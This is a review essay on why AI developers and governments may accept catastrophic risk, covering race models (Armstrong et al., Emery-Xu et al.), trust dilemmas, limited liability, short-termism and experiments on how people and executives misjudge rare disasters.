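Teams in real races rarely have to choose between complete safety and none. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability, which is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

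A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity between the teams. At e = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at e = 1 they regard a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. With n equally ignorant teams, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

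s = μ / (e × n)

and if that comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Greater enmity and more teams both reduce safety. A wider spread of capabilities increases it, because cutting corners then does less to change who wins.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the level of safety depends on the capability gap between the top two. If those two are bitter enemies (e = 1) with a gap of 0.3, the leader can ensure that it isn't overtaken by setting its safety at 0.3. The second team would then have to drop every precaution, guaranteeing a disaster if it won, just to draw level. The leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster to stay ahead, whereas it would have chosen complete safety if no team were close behind.

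When each team knows only its own capability, strong teams can afford to be careful and weak ones gamble. The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

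Where there is any danger, halving the enmity between teams nearly halves it. Going from two teams to five makes disaster more likely than not, whatever the teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, but they can make it safer if capabilities vary widely and each team knows only its own, because a weak and reckless team then has less chance of winning.

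The top row is surprising, because one would expect rivals who know where they stand to behave more sensibly. But it relies on an assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a state's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

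where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when m is 1, 65% when m is 6, and more than 99% when m is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since a small sacrifice of safety buys a larger change in the odds.

Knowing a rival's capability has two opposite effects. States compete less when they discover they are far apart in capability, but cut corners when they discover they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main illustration, the second effect is larger only when m is above about 6. Below that, two states that know each other's capabilities run less risk than two that each know only their own.

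They illustrate this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. If the boast was meant to discourage the Americans, it failed, because they built missiles as fast as they could. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information would probably have calmed that race. But the Sputnik satellite launch in October 1957 spurred competition by proving publicly that the two countries were close. The United States revived a delayed satellite programme and launched its own satellite four months later.

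These cases make the mechanism plausible but don't really test it. Emery-Xu and colleagues choose one example for each combination of gap (large or small) and information (public or private), and one of these, launching a satellite, carried hardly any risk of a shared catastrophe.

For AI, the practical question is how decisive the race is. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine" whose supporters expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead would keep growing until nobody could catch up. People who believe this should expect a very large m and worry when close rivals publish their progress, while those who think followers can copy leaders within months should welcome the openness.

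Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the loser runs dangerous tests during the race, both sides become less careful, because each side's caution removes only part of the danger but that side still bears the full disadvantage of being slower.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

In both of these models, a disaster is at worst as bad as defeat by a bitter enemy. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a disaster to be much worse. Two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

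For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest with only a little luck involved, the formulas imply that a joint pause is stable once C, the harm of extinction relative to the benefit of winning, is above about 1.6. Above about 8.9, each state should pause even if the other races. With twice as much uncertainty about who will win, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. In both cases, a government that thinks extinction is ten times as bad as winning is good should pause without waiting for a treaty.

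This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a state that pauses in this model can still win, and its AI is then certain to be safe. A real pause would not secure either benefit so easily. An unequal race is also harder to stop. Suppose the leader would have an 88% chance of winning if both states made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader should pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard should race, since the leader's pause is its best chance to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, has a more hopeful result when the competitors are only moderately hostile. The laggard then does not use the dangerous technology unless it has already caught up.

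Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. These are weak evidence of what a government would sacrifice to avoid the danger, because it can sign a declaration without giving up much. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

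Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, attack the case for racing from the inside. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other state, including those with nuclear weapons, and that governments know this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and draw three consequences from them:

- A nuclear-armed rival that sees itself about to become defenceless has a reason to attack first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres.
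- An AI strong enough to defeat any army could destroy the state that built it if that state lost control. Such an overwhelming lead probably also requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves little time to work out how to control it.
- Even if the AI obeys, the few people who command it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. A country that raced to protect democracy could lose it at home.

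They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 points if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that races against a cooperative rival therefore gets 8 points less than it would by cooperating, so it should race only out of fear that the rival is already racing.

They also show how that fear can lead a government to risk everyone's lives. For example, the United States might think that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of human extinction. It might also think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and regard Chinese dominance as just as bad as extinction. A state that puts its own survival first will then build superintelligence, but it will hold back if inspections can bring the 20% chance below 10%.

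Inspections don't have to be perfect for this to work. In the two-player game with risks of 50% and 60%, a country had to be two-thirds sure its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If the risks are 70% and 80%, being 18% sure is enough, because there is so little to gain by racing. Katzke and Futerman argue more generally that the worse a race would be for both sides, the less trust they need to avoid it.

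But the argument requires both sides to think that racing is very dangerous. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, which matters because at a perceived risk of 15% the two-player game is still a prisoner's dilemma. According to Amadori and colleagues, the central belief of the dominance doctrine is that its builders will be able to control superintelligence. Someone who believes that will not accept that racing is self-defeating merely because an uncontrolled AI would be terrible. The danger of war is harder for them to dismiss, because it grows with the advantage they hope to win. The danger to democracy gives citizens a good reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter a leader who expects to be one of the people in command.

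Rendall and colleagues also warn that a race could end in war or in loss of control, and that the country that starts the race might lose it. They recommend sharing safety research even with a rival, since no state gains when another loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing seems sensible between countries that are already racing, but it could backfire where both sides hold back only out of fear. If safety research cut the perceived risks in the two-player game from 50% and 60% to 15% and 30%, each side would start racing, and the actual chance of catastrophe would rise from 5% to 30%.

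One side may also be imagining the race. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, he concludes that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks it plausible that a lead in AI could at some point become permanent, so his disagreement is mainly about what China is doing.

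Technology companies have an obvious interest in the story of an AI race with China. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, finds the story in newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the single greatest risk of AI. Rendall and colleagues allow that some of the people spreading the story sincerely believe it, but warn that it could become true by persuading China that it has to race.

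In a prisoner's dilemma, a side does better by racing even if its rival has stopped, so whether the rival is really racing matters less than this debate suggests. It matters much more in a trust dilemma, where each side would prefer to stop if the other did. A leader who says "we would stop if they did" is claiming to be in a trust dilemma, and one can check this by seeing whether the leader tries to find out if the other side would stop. A leader who instead lobbies against the inspections and agreements that would make stopping possible is probably using the rival as an excuse.

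### Keeping the gains and passing on the losses

A company may take too much risk even if it has no competitors. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion can earn $50 billion by releasing a product with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in harm, a little less than the world produces in a year. A disaster would bankrupt the firm, so its expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The shareholders have an expected gain of about $40 billion and should want the release. Society's expected loss is 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion, which is twenty times what the firm earns.

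On these figures, the release is profitable for the firm at any risk below about 5%. If the firm had to pay for all the harm, the release would be profitable only at risks below about 0.05%. The problem is worse for firms with less to lose. A start-up worth $1 billion that stood to gain the same $50 billion would profit on average even if the chance of disaster were 98%.

Lawyers call a firm that can't pay for the harm it causes "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists this as one reason companies take too little care, along with competition for market share and the hope of a government bailout. After an extinction, nobody could sue even a rich firm, because there would be no courts or claimants. A charge equal to the expected harm, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed for dangerous research, avoids this problem because the firm pays it beforehand.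 In the example, the charge would be $1 trillion, and the firm would drop the product.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the gap between private gain and public risk will widen as AI improves. The cost of having an AI do a task is falling quickly, but the cost of checking the result depends on human time and expertise and falls slowly, if at all. If an AI agent can write a piece of software for $10 but an expert needs $1,000 worth of time to make sure it is safe, a firm that skips the check can undercut every firm that pays for it. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, and when something does, much of the damage falls on other people. Catalini and colleagues conclude that releasing unchecked systems becomes "privately rational". They also warn that a second AI used to do the checking may have the same blind spots as the first.

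Shareholders care about a firm's value in ten years because it affects today's share price, but managers may care more about the next set of results. John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives for *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005). 80% said they would cut spending on things like research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project, even if this sacrificed some value, and 78% would give up value for smoother earnings.

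The executives were answering questions about hypothetical choices, and most of those who would trade value for smoothness would give up only a small amount. But people seldom exaggerate how badly they manage a company, so the true figures could be higher. The survey was about ordinary business, not catastrophes. Still, spending on safety is easy to cut for the same reason that research and maintenance are, because the cost appears in this quarter's accounts while the benefit is years away and may never be visible.

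Elections can reward politicians in a similar way. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential election results in each county with federal spending there on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Presidents who want votes therefore have more reason to spend on relief than on preparation.

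This may help to explain why the United States spends less on preventing catastrophes than its own cost-benefit rules would justify. Even sensible voters can contribute to the problem, because a family can see a relief cheque but would need to know a good deal about hydrology to tell that a levee had saved its house. Governments have even less incentive to prevent human extinction, since voters have no previous case to remind them of the danger and nobody would survive to punish a government that had ignored it.

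Roussel and colleagues cite a poll in which 64% of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Healy and Malhotra's findings suggest treating such polls with caution, because people can favour prevention when asked and still vote on other issues. To act on them, a politician would need to believe that the issue could lose them an election.

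### What might hold leaders back

Some incentives discourage risk-taking, because leaders who cause disasters can lose their reputations, insurance cover and lives. Concern for reputation restrains companies fairly well when a product hurts its own buyers, as a car with bad brakes does, because customers go elsewhere. Trout argues that the market disciplines companies much less when an accident mainly harms bystanders. An AI equivalent of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant would also damage the whole industry's reputation. Companies therefore share a reason to prevent such an accident, but each would still prefer its competitors to pay for the precautions.

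Concern for reputation can also make managers less careful. In the survey by Graham and his co-authors, executives tended to say they wanted to meet earnings targets more for the sake of the share price and their own reputations than for their bonuses. Missing a target embarrasses a chief executive within weeks, but a decision that slightly raises the chance of a disaster may never hurt anyone's reputation.

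Insurance looks more promising, because an insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to prevent it. Trout describes insurers that have audited their customers, enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation. But insurance can also increase harm, because insured customers have less reason to be careful, an effect economists call moral hazard, and because some insurers have charged risky customers too little in order to win business.

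Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, thinks that insurance could make AI companies safer if the law required them to insure against catastrophes, ideally through one specialised insurer that they own together. They could not use a captive, an insurer owned by a single company, because that mostly moves risk around inside the company. Trout doesn't expect such an arrangement to appear without government intervention. The proposal's weakness is that an insurer can set aside enough money for a large industrial accident but not for the death of most of humanity. For losses larger than it can pay, it has no more financial reason to be careful than the company it covers.

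Executives and presidents would die in an extinction along with everybody else, and so would their families. Limited liability doesn't protect them from that. A leader who was the only person able to build a dangerous technology would therefore have an excellent reason to be careful.

Competition weakens even this motive. Suppose an executive believes that rival companies will go ahead regardless, with a 20% chance of killing everyone, and that joining them would raise the chance to 21%. Staying out would lower the risk by only one percentage point, which is less than the 1.4% that the rich consumer in Jones's framework would accept for unlimited wealth. An executive who fears death as much as anybody might therefore still join. But every rival can reason the same way, and if twenty of them each add a point, together they create roughly the 20% risk that each one takes as given.

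## The view that people misjudge rare disasters

People often handle small probabilities badly, even when they gain nothing by it. In some experiments they give an unlikely disaster far too much weight, and in others far too little. Leaders who do the same could accept a gamble they would refuse if they understood it, or spend heavily on a very unlikely danger. This problem is separate from competitive pressure, because an executive who joins a dangerous race on the grounds that rivals will run it anyway may still have the odds right.

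### Reading the odds and living with them

According to prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992, people don't use probabilities as stated. Each probability p has a decision weight w(p), which is the influence it actually has on a choice. Manghi and Di Cagno (2026), in *Catastrophic Risk Perception and the Shared Burden Effect*, give the usual formula:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

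If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. If γ is somewhat below 1, small probabilities count for too much and large ones for too little. For a 5% chance and a γ of 0.7, p^γ is 0.123 and (1 − p)^γ is 0.965, which add up to 1.088. Raising that to the power 1/0.7 gives 1.127, and 0.123 / 1.127 is 0.109. The 5% chance therefore affects the choice about as much as an 11% chance should.

Manghi and Di Cagno estimated this weight for 91 people, mostly students in Rome, by asking what certain loss would be as bad as a 5% chance of losing several thousand euros. The losses were imaginary. The median weight was 0.11 and the mean was 0.16, so a few people treated a 5% chance as if it were much more likely.

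This kind of distortion makes people more cautious about disasters. With a γ of 0.7, a leader who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% would act as if it were 17%, and one who put it at 25% would act as if it were 29%. Probability weighting can't explain why such a leader goes ahead, unless they also overweight a small chance of an enormous gain, as people who buy lottery tickets seem to.

The pattern reverses when people learn the odds for themselves. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered 100 Israeli students simple gambles for small sums. Half read the odds. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, and each click on a button showed one random outcome. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which button to play for money.

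| Choice, in points | Took the gamble after reading the odds | Took the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Win 3 for certain, or a 10% chance of winning 32 | 48% | 20% |
| Win 3 for certain, or an 80% chance of winning 4 | 36% | 88% |

In every row, the students who sampled acted as if the rare outcome mattered less. (In the last row, the rare outcome is the 20% chance of winning nothing.) This seems to be mainly because they stopped early. They typically clicked each button about seven times, and an outcome with a 10% chance has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven clicks.

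Later studies found the same effect, but smaller. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which the average gap between the two ways of learning was 18.7 percentage points when one option was safe and 7 points when both were risky, compared with 36 points in the original experiment. Researchers also disagree about the cause. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes Craig Fox and Liat Hadar's argument that the gap is just sampling error, because people who take few samples tend to miss rare events.

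This dispute hardly matters for extinction, because no one's sample of past events includes one. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 61% chance that someone will live through 50 years without seeing it. A minister who reads "1% a year" in a report may overreact at first, but each year without the disaster is then a reason to relax.

Hertwig and Wulff think something like this has happened in South Korea. North Korea carried out 147 missile tests between 1984 and March 2020, and none started a war. On the morning of one test, a journalist in Seoul found hotel guests calmly eating breakfast. The guests may be right to be calm. A long run of harmless tests is some evidence that the next one will be harmless too, but it is weak evidence about a war that might come once in a century.

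Small disasters can also mislead people. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* describes research on people who live on flood plains and refuse even heavily subsidised insurance. The worst flood they remember seems to set a limit on what they worry about. When dams and levees stop the minor floods, people take fewer precautions, and the rare major flood is then so destructive that average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky suggests that people may underestimate extinction for the same reason.

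### Too much fear

People also make the opposite mistake. When an outcome is frightening enough, they may pay almost as much to avoid a tiny chance of it as a large one. Psychologists call this probability neglect. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes an experiment in which people said what they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance of a shock and $10 for a 99% chance. When the threat was a $20 penalty, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance as a 1% chance.

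Sunstein and Zeckhauser ran a similar test, asking Harvard law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some students read only that the disease was cancer, while others also read that it was gruesome and ate away at the internal organs.

| Risk of cancer | Average payment, plain description | Average payment, gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $59 | $211 |
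| 1 in 100,000 | $241 | $250 |

A tenfold difference in risk made a fourfold difference in payment with the plain description, but hardly any difference with the gruesome one. Yet the gruesome description added almost nothing to what the students already knew about cancer. The groups were small, so the exact sums mean little.

Fear of this kind can make people less safe. During the sniper attacks around Washington in October 2002, some residents drove long distances to buy petrol in Virginia. Sunstein and Zeckhauser think such precautions almost certainly increased the risk of death overall, because driving is dangerous too. They expect governments and companies to overreact in similar ways, partly because both have to respond to frightened people.

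### Why people neglect some dangers and overreact to others

How people judge the risk of a disaster depends partly on how easily they can picture it. Yudkowsky describes a study that asked American business students who were due to fly to Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. They offered an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home but only $7.44 to cover the whole trip, which included that flight. An attack on a particular plane is easier to imagine than an attack at some point during a trip. Extinction caused by a technology that doesn't exist yet is harder to imagine than either.

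Recent experience matters too. South Korea responded quickly to Covid-19, and many observers put this down to its botched handling of the 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus. In Manghi and Di Cagno's experiment, the 16 or so people who had been through an extreme event, such as a severe illness, were more averse to losses than the others. They didn't clearly give more weight to a 5% chance. This suggests that experience had changed how bad a disaster seemed to them more than how likely it seemed, though the group was too small to settle the question.

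*Human decision making in black swan situations* (Perfors and Van Dam, 2018) tested whether people round a very small chance down to zero. The study gave 519 Americans points worth less than a dollar each. One group chose between a safe option and an option with higher winnings but about a one-in-1,000 chance of losing every point. Slightly more than half chose the safe option, so they weren't treating one in 1,000 as zero. In the second group, even the safer option carried a one-in-10,000 chance of losing every point, a fifteenth of the chance under the riskier option. Most people chose the riskier option.

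A second experiment made the risks ten times larger, so that the cautious option was clearly better value. Given a single choice between two risky options, a majority still took the riskier one. It also made no difference whether people stood to lose 3,000 or 7,000 points. They seemed to notice whether they could lose everything, but not how likely that was or how much they would lose.

This may help explain the appeal of arguments that caution is dangerous too. Bostrom's comparison with surgery, for instance, depends on the fact that people also die while they wait. A listener who accepts that people can die either way may stop asking which choice is more dangerous and look only at the benefits. This is a guess, since we can't tell how people think about extinction from an experiment whose bonuses averaged less than a dollar.

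### Dividing money between dangers

A leader who wants to prevent extinction also has to decide which causes of it to spend money on. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation with $100 million to divide between three independent dangers. For each danger, participants saw the chance of disaster and how much spending the whole budget on it would reduce that chance. Their goal was to minimise the chance that any of the three disasters would happen.

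Humanity has to survive every danger, so the chance of surviving them all is a product. Let s be the present chance of surviving a danger, a the amount the whole budget would add to that chance, and v the share of the budget spent on it. The aim is to maximise

(s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × (s₃ + a₃v₃)

Elga and colleagues give an example with two dangers. Humanity has a 4% chance of surviving the first and a 40% chance of surviving the second, so it has a 1.6% chance of surviving both. The budget could raise the first figure to 9% or the second to 80%. The second looks like a bargain, because it adds 40 percentage points instead of 5. But surviving the second danger is no use if the first kills everybody:

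- Spending everything on the first danger gives 9% × 40% = 3.6%.
- Spending everything on the second gives 4% × 80% = 3.2%.

Splitting the money is better still. Dangers with a lower ratio s/a should get more. The ratios here are 0.8 and 1, so the formula in Elga and colleagues' paper spends 60% of the budget on the first danger and 40% on the second. The chance of surviving both is then 7% × 56%, or 3.92%.

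The participants spread their money too evenly. They sensibly gave more to dangers that money could reduce a lot, but they gave too little to dangers that humanity was unlikely to survive. Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule to the choices and found that people responded to the effect of money about four-fifths as strongly as the best plan required, but to the chance of survival only about a quarter as strongly.

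Rewording the problem didn't help. One version described the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another also stated the factor by which the budget would multiply that chance, which is close to giving people the answer. The allocations barely changed, and 59% of people failed a comprehension question in the second version, compared with about a third in the others. A leader who passes the rewording test by making the same choice under every description may therefore still be making a mistake.

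It is less clear how much harm this mistake does. In the example with two dangers, an even split gives a 3.9% chance of survival, almost as good as the best plan. The mistake also matters less when humanity will probably survive each danger. Toby Ord estimates the existential risk over the next century at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. On those figures, removing one percentage point of risk from AI is worth only 8% more than removing one from pandemics. Someone who thinks several dangers are likely to kill everybody has much more reason to worry about the multiplication.

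### How bad extinction seems

People may also misjudge how much worse a large disaster is than a small one. Rheinberger and Treich describe "psychophysical numbing", in which each extra death matters less to people as the total grows. In a study of road accidents, Rheinberger found that people's choices fitted a rule in which the harm of d deaths is d^0.84. If the rule held for bigger accidents, people would treat 100 deaths as only 48 times as bad as one. In another study, 222 people compared accidents on the London Underground, and 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in a single accident.

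Prospect theory does not easily explain these results, because people who overweight small probabilities should especially want to avoid rare, large accidents. Rheinberger and Treich suspect that numbing and other effects outweigh this tendency. But dread can reverse the result. In a study of nuclear power, people paid more attention to the size of a possible accident than to its probability. Participants in the road study also said that planners should be held responsible for many small accidents, but they regarded rare large ones as random acts. A leader who expects the public to think this way has less reason to fear being blamed for a catastrophe.

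Extinction differs from other disasters because nobody is left to recover. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The philosopher Derek Parfit had argued that the difference between the second and third outcomes is greater than the difference between the first and second, because extinction destroys the whole future. Among participants who gave this ranking, only 23% of the British, 19% of the Americans and 37% of the Oxford students agreed with him.

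This needn't be an error. Bostrom's main calculation also counts only people now alive, and on that basis the first 80% of deaths are worse than the last 20%. But many participants apparently hadn't thought about the future at all. When British participants read a short instruction to consider the long-term consequences, the share who agreed with Parfit rose to 50%. It rose to 77% when they read that the survivors' descendants would have a very long and wonderful future. The first increase is better evidence that participants had overlooked the future, since the instruction mostly spelled out what the word "extinction" already implies.

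*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence against the view that the public ignores extinction because it seems too unlikely. The median American in the survey put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15%. Experts in an earlier survey gave a median of 6%. But the median American said the chance would have to be 30% before preventing extinction became society's top priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40%.

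How highly people prioritized extinction risk depended heavily on the question. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction alone, 63% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another group of respondents ranked it against seven ordinary problems, and it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

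Two attempts to make people think harder had little effect on these priorities. In one, people first considered a risk to a single city of a million inhabitants. This lowered the chance of extinction at which they would make preventing it the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but they were no more likely than before to favour preventing extinction over other problems. In the other, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply probabilities by consequences. Their priorities stayed the same, and their median estimate of the risk fell from 12% to 5%.

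Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed. People may care more about relieving suffering now, or doubt that anyone knows how to spend the money well. That doubt also applies to Jones's estimates of what to spend on AI safety.

### A danger that everyone shares

Extinction would happen to everybody at once, which may make it seem less urgent. Manghi and Di Cagno gave each of their 91 participants €20 and a 5% chance of losing it. In one condition, the computer drew a separate outcome for each person. In the other, a single draw decided whether everybody in the room lost their money. Each person faced the same risk in both conditions and could pay to remove only their own. They offered an average of €2.21 when the draws were separate and €1.92 when a single draw applied to everybody.

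Both offers are well above the expected loss of €1, so people either still overweighted the 5% chance or strongly disliked the loss. Sharing the risk reduced what they would pay by 13%. That is a modest effect from one small experiment, but Rheinberger and Treich cite an earlier study in which people would also pay less for insurance when their losses were linked to other people's. Perhaps losing €20 hurts less when everyone else in the room loses it too. This makes little sense for extinction, since being killed along with everyone else is no better for the victim than being killed alone.

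### Ordinary people and their leaders

Almost all of these participants were students or members of the public, and Elga and colleagues say that policymakers should be given the same task before anyone draws strong conclusions. Leaders have more practice with large decisions, and some reached the top because they are good at making them. They also have advisers, and a competent analyst would multiply the survival probabilities in Elga and colleagues' problem and recommend the best plan. Only experiments on politicians, officers and executives can show how much these advantages matter.

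Advisers can correct bad arithmetic more easily than they can make up for missing experience, because their data come from the same past as everyone else's. Yudkowsky's example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included two Nobel laureates in economics. Its model, built on historical prices, gave a negligible probability to the market movements of 1998, and the fund lost more than $500 million in a single day.

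A leader's career can be misleading in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines an investment that earns $10 with a probability of 98% and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2%. It loses $10.20 on average, but someone who makes it 34 times has about an even chance of never losing. Companies tend to promote people with records like that, and they can't easily tell which of them were lucky.

Leaders also answer to voters, customers and shareholders, who may misjudge rare disasters even if the leaders themselves don't. A president with perfect judgement might still spend too much on a danger voters dread, and too little on one they expect to face along with everyone else.

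## Whether leaders judge risk differently from other people

Political scientists disagree about whether people in power make the same mistakes about risk as students and members of the public. Emilie Hafner-Burton, Alex Hughes and David Victor argue that experience makes elites' decisions more rational. In *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested legislators in three countries and concluded that they are at least as prone to common errors as the people who elect them.

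Vis and Stolwijk's *In 'A League of Their Own?'* reviews the evidence and finds more support for the view that politicians resemble everyone else than for the view that they differ. It cites work by Hafner-Burton and her co-authors, who looked at 18 traits that could affect political decisions and found evidence of a difference between experienced and inexperienced people in only six. Both views are plausible. An experienced minister has made hundreds of decisions under uncertainty, and parties and voters may have rejected rivals who were bad at it. But ministers seldom learn whether a past decision was good or merely lucky, so they may learn less from experience than one would hope.

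In this debate, "rational" mostly means consistent with expected utility theory, which makes two testable predictions. First, describing the same options in different words shouldn't change anyone's choice. Second, each percentage point of risk should count equally, so a rise from 1% to 2% in the chance of a given loss should matter as much as a rise from 19% to 20%.

### Chief executives playing for money

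In *Are CEOs Expected Utility Maximizers?* (2009), List and Mason tested the second prediction on 29 chief executives of coffee mills at the annual conference of the Costa Rica Coffee Institute. For comparison, 101 students at the University of Costa Rica faced the same choices at a tenth of the stakes. Each executive first earned at least $100 in unrelated experiments, then chose between gambles in 40 pairs. Every gamble could cost them $80, $30 or nothing. A random draw then picked one of the 40 pairs, and everyone played the gamble they had chosen from it.

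One of the comparisons looked like this:

| | Chance of losing $80 | Chance of losing $30 | Chance of losing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Second gamble | 10% | 40% | 50% |

The first gamble costs $20.50 on average and the second costs $20. Someone who prefers the first is in effect paying 50 cents to halve the chance of the worst outcome.

Neither the executives' nor the students' choices fitted expected utility theory. For both groups, the importance of an extra percentage point of risk depended on how high the risk already was. The groups differed slightly. Executives tended to need less compensation than students for a small increase in the probability of the worst outcome when that outcome was fairly unlikely. But they tended to be more cautious than students when the extreme outcomes (losing $80 or losing nothing) were likely compared with the middle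 one.

List and Mason then used fitted curves to estimate the most a typical person would pay to cut the worst possible loss from $80 to $30. Removing a 10% chance of the $80 loss saves $5 on average, and the typical person would pay up to $3.53. Removing a 5% chance saves $2.50, and the limit was $2.69. They conclude that cost-benefit analysis substantially understates what people will pay to avoid unlikely large losses, but these figures support that only for the 5% risk, and only barely. The calculated payments are also identical for executives and students, which is odd because List and Mason's own tests show that the two groups chose differently, and those choices are better evidence than the calculations.

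The experiment gives good reason to doubt that business experience makes people maximize expected utility. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because the worst outcome always had a probability between 1% and 20%. The executives could also lose only money they had earned an hour earlier, so none of them could leave with less than they had brought.

Executives don't talk about risk much like expected utility theorists either. In *Managerial Perspectives on Risk and Risk Taking* (1987), James March and Zur Shapira concluded from interviews and surveys of executives that managers are rather insensitive to estimates of probability. Managers' willingness to take risks depended heavily on which performance target they were focused on. They also distinguished sharply between gambling and taking risks, which they thought a skilled manager could control. An executive with this outlook might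 take "a 10% chance of catastrophe" to describe a hard problem that skill can control, when the person giving the figure meant it as the odds of a gamble.

### How legislators did on the standard tests

Sheffer and colleagues gave legislators in Belgium, Canada and Israel a series of policy problems on tablets and laptops during face-to-face interviews. Samples of citizens answered the same questions online. In all, 154 legislators took the framing test, a version of Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, and up to 382 took the others. *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”* gives these results:

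| | Legislators | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the gamble when the options described lives saved | 41% | 36% |
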